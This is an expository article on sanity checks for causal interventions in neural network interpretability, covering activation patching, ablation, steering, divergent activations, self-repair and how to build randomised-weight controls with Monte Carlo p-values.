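# Randomised-weight controls and other sanity checks for causal interventions in neural networks

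## What interventions on activations are meant to show

A neural network is a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights, which training tunes on examples. Nobody writes the resulting computation by hand, so researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what it is. They often do this by intervening on activations, the numbers a network produces midway through a computation. They change some of the activations, let the rest of the computation run, and take the change in output as evidence of what those activations represent.

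Some of these changes in output would also appear in a network that has learned nothing. A randomised-weight control checks for them by repeating the analysis on a network with the same architecture but with random numbers in place of some or all of the learned weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects reports that five families of interpretability method, including two that rely on interventions, have produced plausible-looking explanations for random networks.

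### Weights, activations and the residual stream

Each layer of a neural network multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products and passes the sums through a simple non-linear function, such as one that turns negative values into zero. The results are called activations. For example, a unit with weights 2 and −1 has an activation of 5 when its inputs are 3 and 1, and an activation of 1 when both inputs are 1. The weights stay fixed after training, while the activations change with the input.

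Neural networks usually start training with random weights. The language models in *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (2026), for example, start by default with weights drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 0.02. Training then adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the error on the training examples. An untrained network already has its full architecture, turns different inputs into different activations, and gives an output for each input, but it contains nothing learned from data.

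Most of the work on interventions concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns each one a vector, which a stack of blocks then updates. Each block has an attention module, which lets a position draw on earlier positions in the text, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms each position on its own. Both add their output to the vector that is already there:

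state after the block = state before the block + attention output + MLP output

This accumulating vector is called the residual stream. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the model's running state for a token. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows, by writing out the sum, that the state at any depth is the original token vector plus everything that earlier modules have written, apart from some rescaling between steps. A last step turns the final state into a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the more probable it is as the next token.

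Because a transformer's residual stream is a sum of module outputs, a researcher can remove or replace one module's contribution and leave the others as they were. Anything a researcher adds to the stream also has a direct route to the output, whether the weights are trained or random.

### Encoded information and used information

The older way to study activations is to read them without changing them. A researcher freezes the network, collects its activations on labelled inputs, and trains a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the labels from the activations. If the probe can tell nouns from verbs in new sentences, the activations contain information about parts of speech.

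The probe is a separate model, however, so its success is weak evidence of what the original network does. Yonatan Belinkov's review *Probing Classifiers* (2021) treats this as a main limitation of the method, because probing may reveal a correlation between activations and a property without showing that the network uses the property in its predictions. For example, suppose a unit copies part of the input exactly, and every weight leading out of it is zero. A probe will recover that part of the input perfectly from the unit, but removing the unit would not change the network's output. In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) constructed a small network in which a probe finds information that, by design, has no causal role.

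Information is encoded in a network if some procedure can recover it from the activations, and it is used if the network's output depends on it. Trained networks can encode information without using it. Ravichander and colleagues (2021) showed, according to *Before the Choice* (2026), that probes can score highly on properties that a model does not need for its task. Elazar and colleagues (2021) deleted the information. They fitted a linear probe, erased the direction in activation space that it relied on, and repeated this until linear probes could no longer recover the information. They then measured how much the network's behaviour had changed. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) reports their conclusion that ordinary probe accuracy does not correlate with a property's importance to the task.

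Results like these led researchers to use interventions. If changing an activation changes the output, the activation at least lies on some causal path to the output, which a probe cannot establish.

### Four interventions

Ablation is the crudest of these interventions. The researcher replaces a component's activation with zero, its average, or its value on an unrelated input, and checks how the model's performance changes. A large drop suggests that the component was contributing to that performance.

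Activation patching copies an activation from one run of a model into another. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes three runs. The clean run processes "The Eiffel Tower is in", and the researcher stores its activations. The corrupted run processes "The Colosseum is in". The patched run processes the Colosseum prompt again, with one component's activation replaced by the stored one from the clean run. If the model now answers "Paris", patching that activation was enough to change the answer. Repeating the patch for every component shows which ones have a large effect.

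Patching clean activations into a corrupted run tests whether they are sufficient to restore the behaviour, while patching corrupted activations into a clean run tests whether the original activations were necessary to maintain it. Stefan Heimersheim and Neel Nanda's guide *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) works through a small circuit that responds to the words "Nobel Peace". The sufficiency test identifies a single neuron, while the necessity test also identifies an attention head in the layer before it and the word embeddings, so a researcher who ran only one test would find a different circuit depending on which they chose.

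An interchange intervention is a patch whose result is predicted by a hypothesised algorithm. Geiger and colleagues illustrate it with a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that the network first computes x + y, stores that subtotal somewhere, and then adds z. On the input (4, 5, 6) the subtotal is 9, so an algorithm that processed (1, 2, 3) with that subtotal swapped in would return 9 + 3 = 12. The researcher makes the corresponding swap in the network, at the location thought to store the subtotal, and checks whether the output is 12. An output of 6, the normal answer for (1, 2, 3), would mean that the swap had no effect, and 15 would suggest that the location held all three numbers. If the network's output matches the algorithm's on every pair of inputs, the location plays the causal role of the subtotal.

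Real networks seldom match the prediction on every pair, so researchers report the interchange intervention accuracy, which is the share of swaps that come out as predicted. They first have to find the location to swap. Geiger and colleagues tried many candidates, while later methods, such as distributed alignment search, train a transformation of the activations to make the swaps succeed, so in both cases the reported accuracy is the best result of a search.

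Steering adds a vector to a network's activations to push the output in a chosen direction. One common method is to take the average activation over prompts that a model refuses and subtract the average over similar prompts that it answers, which gives a vector v. During a new run, the researcher replaces the activation h with h + αv, where α sets the strength. Barez and colleagues report that vectors of this kind reliably shift refusal, helpfulness and style, though a vector found on one set of prompts may fail on another. A large enough α can also put the network in an off-distribution state, meaning one it does not reach on ordinary inputs.

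### Scoring a patch

Patches rarely flip an answer cleanly from "Rome" to "Paris", so researchers need a graded measure. A common choice is the logit difference, here the logit for "Paris" minus the logit for "Rome". Zhang and Nanda scale it by the gap between the clean and corrupted runs:

patch score = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

For example, if the logit difference is 4 in the clean run, −2 in the corrupted run and 2.5 in the patched run, the patch has closed 4.5 of the 6-point gap between the corrupted and clean runs, so the score is 4.5 / 6 = 0.75. A score of 1 means full restoration and 0 means no change from the corrupted run. Barez and colleagues point out that scores can fall outside this range. If the patched difference were −3.5, which is further from the clean value than the corrupted run's −2, the score would be −0.25.

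The score depends on the choice of corrupted run. Zhang and Nanda compared swapping the subject of the prompt, as in the Colosseum example, with adding random noise to the subject's token vectors. In GPT-2 XL, an older language model, the peak effect for factual questions was two to five times higher with noise than with swapping. They recommend swapping because they suspect that noise puts the network off distribution and disturbs the mechanism under study.

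A subtler limitation is that the division removes the scale of the logit differences. An untrained network might have logit differences of only 0.04 in the clean run, −0.02 in the corrupted run and 0.025 in the patched run. These values barely favour either city, but the score is again 0.75. Because the formula compares a network only with itself, a network with random weights can score as high as a trained one.

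### Three claims that often run together

Suppose a real experiment does give 0.75 for some component of a trained model. A write-up might make any of these claims on the strength of it:

- This intervention changed the output.
- This component carries the information about which city is right.
- The network normally computes the answer with this component, in this way.

Only the claim about the output is a measurement. The other two are inferences, and each needs something that the score does not supply.

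To show that the component carries the information about the city, a researcher has to rule out the effects of anything else the patch copied. The Eiffel Tower and Colosseum prompts also differ in country, language associations and wording, and the copied vector may contain traces of all of these. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) also proves that the standard patching effect mixes a component's own contribution with its interactions with other components. In tests on GPT-2's circuit for completing sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", patching made some components look more important than they were and missed others.

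Small effects are just as hard to interpret. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, ablated attention layers in a 7-billion-parameter language model and found that a later attention layer often increased its own contribution, partly compensating for the ablated layer. A component can therefore contribute to the intact network's output even if removing it has little effect.

The claim about normal computation is the most ambitious and usually the one readers care about, but a successful patch can be misleading evidence for it. The survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) cites a result by Makelov and colleagues (2024) in which a patch produces the expected output through components that are disconnected or dormant in the ordinary run. The intervention causes the output, but by a route the network was not using. *Causality is Key for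 Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the limits of such evidence with refusal. An experiment that induces refusal by changing activations supports the claim that intervening there changes refusal under the tested conditions. It does not show that the researcher has found *the* refusal mechanism, or that the effect will survive new attempts to trick the model into complying.

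Papers often word one of these claims so that it can be read as a stronger one. Joshi and colleagues annotated 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and judged that about half could be read as stronger than their evidence supports. That figure depends on how they ranked verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", and they attribute the gap more to unsettled terminology than to unreliable findings. Still, readers who take "encodes" at face value will often conclude more than the experiments showed.

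### What a control adds

A control runs the same procedure in a case where the effect of interest cannot be present. The best-known example in this literature comes from neuroscience. In 2009, Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and analysed the scan in the usual way. The analysis found spots in the brain whose signal predicted the emotional content of the photographs. Because the fish was dead, this result was enough to show that something was wrong, even before anyone located the fault. The analysis had tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests.

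An untrained network can also serve as a control. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026) gave the language model Claude the weights of small networks to read, included some untrained ones, and always allowed "untrained" as an answer. If Claude confidently named a task for random weights, it would be guessing from prior expectations, and its correct answers about trained networks would deserve less credit.

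Such a control can overturn a finding. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (A S, Ranasinghe and Tam, 2025) studied a network that assembles candidate drug molecules step by step. Linear probes recovered chemical properties from its activations with high accuracy, but they did essentially as well on a random network of the same architecture, with drug-likeness scores within 0.005 of each other. The activations encoded the properties because of the architecture and the input format, rather than because the network had learned chemistry.

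Randomised-weight controls can also support the claim that a feature depends on training. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) describes a search for interpretable features in three language models and in randomly initialised copies. Of 175 candidates, none reached the threshold in the random copies of Qwen 3.5-4B and Gemma 3-4B, and 11 did in the copy of Mistral 7B. This is decent evidence that the features depend on training, but each copy used a single random seed, so the comparison cannot measure how much the result varies between random networks, which a proper statistical test requires.

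Different comparisons test different things. Elazar and colleagues also removed the same number of randomly chosen directions as they had for the real property, to check that the damage was specific to that property. This control leaves the trained weights in place. Geiger and colleagues compared two trained networks on a test of logical inference between sentences. The one that scored 88% partly matched their hypothesised algorithm, and a simpler one that scored 46% did not. The contrast is encouraging, but the weaker network had fitted over 99% of its training examples, so it cannot substitute for a network without learned structure.

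Barez and colleagues list missing baselines among the field's persistent problems. For an intervention, the relevant baseline tests whether the same procedure would give the same result on a network that had learned nothing. If it would, the result is not evidence of a learned mechanism, however large the patch score.

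## How an intervention can create its own effect

Some patch scores are determined by a transformer's architecture and are the same whatever its weights. Other effects arise because the intervention puts the network in a state it never reaches on real inputs, or because the researcher replaced an activation with zero when using its average would have given a different result. Redundancy leads to the opposite error, in which removing a component that matters changes almost nothing. A network with random weights reproduces only some of these problems.

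### Scores that the architecture guarantees

Take the Eiffel Tower prompt as the clean run and the Colosseum prompt as the corrupted one, and suppose for simplicity that each name is a single token, so that the prompts differ at one position. Let z be the residual state at the last position after the last block. To get from z to the logits, the network only has to normalise z (rescale it to a standard size) and multiply it by a fixed matrix U:

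logits = U · normalise(z)

Nothing else in the network enters this formula. If a researcher copies z from the clean run into the corrupted run, the patched logits equal the clean ones, and so

patch score = (clean − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = 1

The derivation never uses the values of the weights. It requires the clean and corrupted logit differences to be unequal, since the formula would otherwise divide by zero. A network with random weights will almost always meet this condition.

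The same thing happens at the input end of the network. Before the first block, the state at each position depends only on the token there and the position itself. Copying the clean state into the one position where the prompts differ therefore turns the corrupted input into the clean input. Every later activation then matches the clean run, and the score is again 1.

Researchers often plot patch scores as a grid of token positions against layers. In any transformer, this grid starts with a 1 at the name that differs between the prompts and 0 everywhere else, and it ends with a 1 at the last position and 0 everywhere else. Patching all positions at once gives 1 at every layer, so at least one position must always carry the difference between the prompts. An untrained transformer would therefore also produce a grid in which information seems to move from the name to the end of the sentence.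 The layers where this happens and the heads responsible do depend on the weights, so evidence of learning has to come from those details. *Logical Judgments Under Pressure* (2026), which uses patching to study how learned prefixes change a model's answers to syllogisms, leaves out the final block because patching the answer token there is "mechanically close to reading out the unprefixed logits".

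At least one published study has run patches on a randomised language model. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020) examines gender bias in GPT-2. After "The nurse said that", the trained model gives "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of about 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" raises the ratio to 13.1. The total effect of the swap is the proportional change in the ratio, 13.1 / 0.14 − 1, or about 92.6. A neuron's indirect effect is the proportional change when the prompt still reads "nurse" but the neuron is patched with its value from the "man" prompt.

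Winobias and Winogender are sets of sentences in which a pronoun could refer to either of two people.

| Test sentences | Random weights | Trained weights |
|---|---|---|
| Professions ("The nurse said that") | 0.12 | 112.28 |
| Winobias | 0.07 | 0.25 |
| Winogender | 0.05 | 0.10 |

Patching a few attention heads in the middle layers of the trained model produced much larger indirect effects than patching the others, and the random model showed no such pattern. Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues applied the same measure to subject-verb agreement in *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models* (2021). Total effects were always near zero with random weights, but ranged from 1,000 to 5,000 in trained GPT-2 models when the subject and verb were adjacent.

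Both papers report raw effects, whereas the patch score divides out their scale. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* notes that patching all the neurons at once yields the total effect by definition. The patch score would therefore be 1 for both the trained model and the random one. Raw effects don't always distinguish the two clearly, though. On Winogender, the trained model's effect is only twice the random model's, and the comparison uses a single random network.

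### States that no input produces

Suppose a unit computes y = ReLU(3 − h), where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, and h lies between 4 and 6 on every real input. On those inputs 3 − h is negative, so y is 0. A researcher who zero-ablates h sets y to 3. If y feeds into the logit for "Paris", that logit jumps, and the researcher measures a large effect of h on the answer.

Setting h to 0 changes the output, but on real inputs y stays at 0 for every value h takes, so the network never uses this path.

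The effect in this example can also occur in an untrained network. Test prompts usually share a template, so their activations cluster together even without training, and some units will be inactive across the whole cluster until an ablation activates them. A randomised-weight control can therefore roughly indicate how often zero-ablation produces effects like this. It cannot show whether a particular effect in the trained network arose this way, because the random network has different inactive units.

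In *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) studied how often interventions move activations outside the range the network produces naturally. They call such activations divergent, and note that some experiments multiply a feature's value by up to 15.

Even a patch that uses only natural values can put a network into a state that no input produces. Suppose the network's natural states fill a disc of radius r centred on the origin. The points (r, 0) and (0, r) are both on the edge of the disc, but copying the first coordinate of (r, 0) into (0, r) gives (r, r), which is about 1.41r from the centre and so outside the disc. Grant and colleagues prove that exhaustively swapping coordinates eventually produces a point outside the region of natural states, unless that region is a box aligned with the axes. The proof depends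 only on the region's shape, so it also applies to untrained networks.

Grant and colleagues also compared natural and altered activations for three common methods: adding the difference between two averages, replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and distributed alignment search. They used the earth mover's distance, which is roughly how far the points in one cloud must move to turn it into another. All three methods produced larger distances than a comparison of natural activations with themselves. This shows that divergence is common but, as they say themselves, it does not show that the conclusions drawn with these methods are wrong.

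Whether divergence is harmful depends on how the rest of the network processes it. If the next layer multiplies its input by a matrix W, and the intervention adds a vector v for which Wv = 0, then W(h + v) = Wh and the layer's output is unchanged. The output is also unchanged if the layer uses only the sign of a number and the intervention changes only its size. Grant and colleagues call such divergence harmless, but add that this depends on the claim being made. A claim about single weights could still fail, because individual products within the matrix multiplication may have changed even though the changes cancel out in the sum.

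Their example of pernicious divergence is a small network that scores a state as class A if any of three hidden units is active, and as class B otherwise. The third unit computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − x₄). There are two natural states for each class:

- Class A: (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0)
- Class B: (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1)

The sum inside the third unit is 0 for both A states and −1 and −2 for the B states, so the unit is inactive on all four. Adding the average A state minus the average B state, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to the first B state gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), which raises the third unit's sum to 0.5. The other two units stay inactive, but the network answers A. An experimenter would see the predicted change of answer, but it is produced by a unit that no natural A state activates. When Grant and colleagues moved the altered state to the nearest point between the two natural A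 states, the effect disappeared.

Such a patch can also have effects that the original test doesn't detect. In an extended version of the network, a signal from the surrounding context can trigger a third answer, C. A signal of 0.8 is normally too weak to do so, but it is strong enough once the patch has activated the third unit. Researchers can't rule out every such change, because that would require testing every possible context. The risk is greater when they train the patched direction to produce the expected output, because the training objective depends only on the output and not on how the network produces it.

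The proposed remedy adds a penalty to that kind of search. For each swap, the researcher collects natural states in which the variables already have the values that the swap should create, averages them, and penalises the distance between the altered state and this average. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty reduced divergence while leaving interchange intervention accuracy intact. In a synthetic task with ten classes, training on the penalty alone lowered the earth mover's distance from 0.032 to 0.007, while accuracy went from 0.997 to 0.999. Grant and colleagues then trained alignments on one group of classes and tested them on another. Alignments that produced more divergence in training were less accurate in the test, and divergence explained 73% of the variance in test accuracy.

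That last result is the best evidence here that divergence matters in practice, although it comes from a very simple setting. Grant and colleagues acknowledge that reducing the distance lowers the risk of activating a hidden route but doesn't eliminate it. An average can also be a strange target. In their own three-unit network, the average of the two A states is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), which activates none of the units, so the network classifies it as B.

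### Zero, mean, noise or another prompt's value

Ablation requires a replacement value, and the common choices give different results even in the ReLU example. Suppose h is 5 on the input in question and also 5 on average:

| Replacement | New value of h | y | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 3 | Zero may be far outside the natural range |
| Mean | 5 | 0 | The average may match no real input |
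| Added noise, here −3 | 2 | 1 | The noise may disrupt other computations |
| Resampled from another prompt | 4 to 6 | 0 | Results vary with the prompt chosen |

Resampling looks safest because it uses values the network really produces, but it is noisy. McGrath and colleagues drew replacements from 15 other prompts for each ablation. On average this removed the layer's direct contribution to the answer, but individual replacements varied considerably. A resampled value can also clash with the rest of the network's state, as in the disc example.

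Noise has a worse record. Zhang and Nanda traced the discrepancy between noise and token swaps to particular attention heads in GPT-2 small. In their task, indirect object identification, the model completes sentences like the earlier one about John and Mary with the name that appears only once. Heads called name movers copy that name to the output, and on clean prompts they placed 58% of their attention on it. Swapping one name for the other preserved this pattern with the roles exchanged, but adding noise left 26% of the attention on one name and 21% on the other.

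Restoring the clean activations of the heads that steer the name movers then brought the logit difference to 1.04 after a swap, but to only 0.49 after noise. The noise had evidently damaged something beyond the information it was meant to remove. An untrained network has no name movers to damage, so repeating the experiment on one would probably not have exposed the problem.

Zhang and Nanda advise swapping tokens, but later work shows that two natural-looking swaps can give different circuits. Vaidvanathan and colleagues compared exchanging the two names with replacing every name with an unrelated one, so that no name occurs twice. With unrelated names, one of the induction heads (heads that help continue repeated patterns) ranked second in importance out of 144. With exchanged names, none of the four induction heads ranked in the top 26. The exchanged prompt still contains a repeated name,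 so the components that detect repetition behave much the same in both runs, and patching reveals little of their role.

They also point out that the original study of this circuit used mean ablation, which inserts activations that no prompt produces. Besides keeping the corrupted prompt natural, the researcher therefore has to choose which difference between the prompts the patch should carry.

### When ablation finds too little

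Self-repair, which McGrath and colleagues named the hydra effect, makes a component look less important than it is, whereas the errors so far mostly do the opposite. They illustrate it with a toy equation in which the output is y = x + f. Normally x supplies the correct value u, and f is 0. If x takes any other value, f switches to u. Setting x to 0 therefore leaves y at u, so the ablation effect is zero even though x had supplied the whole output.

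To measure this in their 7-billion-parameter model, they compared the direct contributions of later layers before and after each ablation on 1,209 factual prompts. The response was strongest for ablations in the middle layers, where it restored about 70% of the lost logit. Backups taking over accounted for only part of this. Some late MLPs normally push down the leading answer, and they push less when an ablated attention layer stops promoting it. At layer 23 of 32, this weaker suppression accounted for almost the whole response.

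An earlier explanation was that dropout, a training method that randomly disables units, causes models to learn backup components. McGrath and colleagues ruled this out as a general cause because their model was trained without dropout. They conjecture that training itself may occasionally break components and so reward redundancy.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows how large the error can be. GPT-2 small normally favours the correct name by a logit difference of 2.57. Removing its three main name movers lowers this by only 0.28, which makes them look dispensable, but the combined direct contribution of eight known backup heads rises from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the name movers and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

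Some of this compensation could come from the architecture. Transformers divide the residual state by its overall size before using it, so removing one part enlarges the others. For example, a state of (3, 4) has length 5 and normalises to (0.6, 0.8). Removing the first part leaves (0, 4), which normalises to (0, 1). The second part has grown by a quarter, although no component has changed its output in response to the removal. An untrained network with normalisation would show this too.

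Gong and colleagues tested for rescaling by holding the divisors at their clean-run values. The backup heads kept about 80% of their growth in importance, so rescaling explains little of the effect in this circuit. It is less certain which heads are backups. Vaidvanathan and colleagues found that three of the supposed backup heads had about the same effect whether or not the name movers were present, while another's effect rose from 0.05 to 0.31. The two papers use different replacement values and different measures, which may explain some of the disagreement.

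A randomised-weight control can expose an effect that arises without learning, but it offers little protection when self-repair hides a component's role, because there is no effect to compare. If the trained and random networks both gave near-zero results, the component would appear to do nothing.

### Patching and ablation measure different things

Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, proves that a component can pass a patching test and fail an ablation test even in a network with no self-repair mechanism. The proof assumes that each component adds its own number to a total s, and that the network answers A if s is positive and B if s is negative.

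Suppose there are two such components. On input A each adds 1, so s = 2. On input B each adds −0.5, so s = −1. Now intervene on one component during the run on input B:

- Patching in its value from input A gives s = 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and the answer flips to A.
- Ablating it gives s = 0 − 0.5 = −0.5, and the answer stays B.

Patching either component is sufficient to flip the answer, but neither component is necessary for the original answer. Patching changes s by the component's value on A minus its value on B, which is 1.5 here. Ablation subtracts the component's value on B from s, which raises s by 0.5 here. The size of one change doesn't limit the size of the other. The opposite case is also possible. If a component adds −2 to s on both inputs, patching it has no effect, but ablating it moves s from −1 to 1 and flips the answer.

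In this model, ablation is a patch whose replacement value is zero, so the disagreement again comes from the choice of replacement value. The theorem doesn't depend on training, so it also holds for random weights. Khemais also found a milder form of the disagreement in a small transformer trained to look up values by their keys. Patching one MLP flipped 85% of the answers, but ablating the weights that feed it still left 57% of answers correct.

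The theorem treats components as independent, which they are not in a real transformer. Removing an attention head, for instance, changes the input to the MLP that follows it. For the corresponding problem in activation patching, Khemais cites the interaction term that Vaidvanathan and colleagues identified. It appears when a researcher patches the same component in both directions:

- Restoring effect = corrupted run with the clean component − corrupted run
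- Removing effect = clean run − clean run with the corrupted component
- Interaction = removing effect − restoring effect

Suppose the output is 1 if at least one of two components supplies the answer, and 0 otherwise. Restoring one component raises the output from 0 to 1, but removing one from the clean run changes nothing, so the interaction is −1. If the output instead needs both components, restoring one leaves it at 0 and removing one from the clean run lowers it from 1 to 0, so the interaction is +1.

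Real heads show both patterns. The strongest name mover in GPT-2 small has a restoring effect of 2.575 and a removing effect of 0.294, which gives an interaction of −2.281. It ranks first among the 144 heads by restoring effect and twelfth by removing effect. Heads that detect repeated names have restoring effects near zero and matter almost entirely through interaction, because their output is useful only when later heads can act on it.

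Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove that the size of the interaction depends on how much the patched component's output changes between the two prompts, how much everything that bypasses the component changes, and how nonlinearly the rest of the network responds. The interaction is zero if the rest of the network responds linearly or if nothing bypasses the patch. For example, nothing bypasses a patch of the whole residual state at the last position after the last block, so patching in either direction gives the full effect in any transformer.

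For this reason, prompts that differ very little give more consistent results. When a single noun changed from singular to plural, the two rankings of heads in GPT-2 small had a correlation of 0.996. For indirect object identification with unrelated names, the correlation was 0.509 in GPT-2 small and 0.15 in GPT-2 medium.

Interactions also make it unsafe to add up the effects of single patches. Replacing the outputs of all 26 heads in the published circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but replacing those of all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The heads outside the circuit help the model while the circuit is intact, but push it towards the wrong name once the circuit's outputs are replaced.

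An untrained transformer is also nonlinear, since it has the same activation functions and normalisation as a trained one. Its components should therefore interact too, though a researcher would have to measure how strongly. Hand-built test networks are a less reliable guide to the interactions in trained models. Vaidvanathan and colleagues examined 129 small transformers whose weights a compiler had set to carry out known programs, and 99 of them had essentially no interaction for any component. Researchers use such networks to test circuit-finding methods, so a method that does well on them has been tested against little of the interaction present in trained language models.

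## How to build a randomised-weight control

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* frames the control as a hypothesis test. The researcher chooses which parts of the network to randomise, reruns the whole analysis on the randomised network, and scores the result the same way as for the trained network. Repeating this with new random weights each time produces a null distribution, and the researcher checks where the trained network's score falls in it. Most of the difficulty is in deciding what to randomise and what counts as the whole analysis.

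### What to randomise

Replacing every weight is the simplest option, but it removes all the network's learning at once. Replacing only some of the weights keeps part of that learning, which helps to locate the source of a score.

| What changes | What stays the same | Question |
|---|---|---|
| All weights, reset to random starting values | Architecture, inputs, method of analysis | Would the score appear if the network had learned nothing? |
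| All blocks | Learned embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens) | Is the result already present in the embeddings? |
| One block | All other learned weights | Does the result depend on what this block learned? |
| All weights, shuffled or redrawn within each matrix | The typical size of the weights in each matrix | Would weights of this size give the result by themselves? |
| The orientation of the activations | Their lengths and the angles between them | Does the result depend on particular directions? |
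| The amount of training (an early checkpoint) | Architecture, starting weights, order of the training data | When in training does the result appear? |

Embeddings should have their own row because they already contain much of the information a probe might find. *What you can cram into a single vector* (2018) fed learned word vectors into an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text one word at a time, and left the LSTM's own weights random. A probe could tell past from present tense 89.2% of the time, against 89.5% when the LSTM had learned to translate English into French. Averaging the word vectors gave 89.1%, so the embeddings explain nearly all of this result. They don't explain how well the probe could detect whether someone had replaced a word in the sentence. Averaged word vectors gave 54.2% on that task, barely better than guessing, but the random LSTM reached 73.3% and the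 translation-trained one 73.2%, so the architecture must have contributed something.

The size of the weights matters too, because training changes it. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) redrew each weight matrix from a normal distribution with the mean and variance of the trained matrix. They compared the redrawn networks with the models' actual starting weights, which are available for Pythia, a family of open language models. On several measures of sparse-autoencoder quality, the redrawn networks resembled the trained ones more closely than the starting networks did. Heap and colleagues suspect weight size is the reason. If so, a researcher who uses only starting weights as a control may attribute a difference to learning when it comes from weight size.

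Randomising one block gives a more local test, but the result is harder to interpret. The later blocks learned to work with the original block's output, so a lower score may mean only that the random block is giving them inputs unlike those they saw in training. To test saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that affect a classifier's answer, researchers have extended the idea by randomising one layer after another, from the output back towards the input.

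Random rotation takes little compute, but it can't work as a control for some analyses. It multiplies every activation vector h by the same matrix R, which preserves lengths and angles. If a linear probe computes w · h on the original activations, a probe with weights Rw computes (Rw) · (Rh) = w · h on the rotated ones. A retrained linear probe can therefore do exactly as well as before, whether or not the network learned anything. Rotation is more useful for testing claims about individual neurons or, if the researcher leaves later layers unrotated, about how those layers use the activations.

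Early checkpoints show when an effect develops. *CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024) tracked a one-billion-parameter Pythia model as it learned to prefer "any" to "some" after a negated subject ("No athlete that ... has landed"). By step 1,000, interventions had an effect at the main verb, and by step 3,000 the effect had spread to intermediate words such as "that". However, checkpoints from one training run start from the same initial weights, so they are not independent draws from a null distribution.

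Heap and colleagues also included a control that keeps the trained weights but replaces each token's embedding with fresh noise every time the token occurs. They expected scores near chance, because a word no longer has a consistent representation. This control is worth adding to any set, because a score that stays high under it probably doesn't depend on the network.

### Rerunning the whole analysis

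The researcher has to redo every step that depended on the trained network, including fitting the probe, steering vector or alignment map and choosing the layer. The control is far too easy to pass if the researcher reuses a direction found in the trained network. That direction has no special role in the random network, so the effect will be near zero even if the original finding was purely a product of the search.

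Picking the best layer is also a search. Suppose scores in random networks average 0.50 at each of 12 layers, with a standard deviation of 0.06, and vary independently from layer to layer. The best of the 12 will then average about 0.60. If a trained network's best layer scores 0.62, that is 0.12 above the average for a single random layer but only about 0.02 above the average for the best of 12. A fair comparison should therefore use the best layer from every network, trained or random.

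Settings such as the learning rate raise the same problem. If the researcher tunes them on the trained network and reuses them on the random ones, some of the gap between their results may come from the tuning. Each random network should get the same number of tuning attempts, the same amount of data and the same stopping rule as the trained network.

### The p-value and the effect size

Let B be the number of random networks. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* uses the standard Monte Carlo p-value:

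p = (1 + number of null scores at least as high as the observed one) / (B + 1)

The formula treats the trained network as one more draw. If its score came from the same distribution as the random networks' scores, it would be equally likely to take any rank among the B + 1 networks, so it would rank first by chance with probability 1/(B + 1). Without the ones added to the numerator and denominator, a researcher could report a p-value of zero after testing only three random networks, provided the trained network outscored them all.

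| Random networks that score at least as high | p with B = 20 | p with B = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/21 ≈ 0.048 | 1/101 ≈ 0.010 |
| 1 | 2/21 ≈ 0.095 | 2/101 ≈ 0.020 |
| 4 | 5/21 ≈ 0.238 | 5/101 ≈ 0.0495 |
| 5 | 6/21 ≈ 0.286 | 6/101 ≈ 0.059 |

With 20 random networks, the trained one has to beat them all for the p-value to fall below the usual threshold of 0.05. With 100, up to four can match or beat it. The test is valid for any number of random networks, B, but a small B limits how strong the evidence can be. Running thousands of prompts through one random network doesn't increase B. The study of gender bias in GPT-2 compared the trained model with a single random one, a comparison for which the smallest possible p-value is 1/2.

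Because the p-value depends only on rank, researchers also need a measure of how far apart the scores are. A common one is

z = (observed score − mean null score) / standard deviation of the null scores

For example, suppose a probe scores 0.80 on a trained network, guessing would score 0.50, and random networks average 0.74 with a standard deviation of 0.02. The trained network scores 30 points above guessing but only 6 points above the average random network, which gives z = 3. The write-up should also report the raw difference, because even a small difference can give a large z when the random networks' scores vary little.

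### Random encoders and control tasks

Researchers used random networks as baselines for probes well before the current debate about interventions. Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, trained probes to label words with their parts of speech. Given all the available labelled data, probes on an untrained LSTM came within 3 percentage points of those on the best trained model. On a harder task with 1,327 grammatical labels, the gap was 8 points. *No Training Required* (2019) found that trained sentence encoders beat random ones by less than its authors had hoped.

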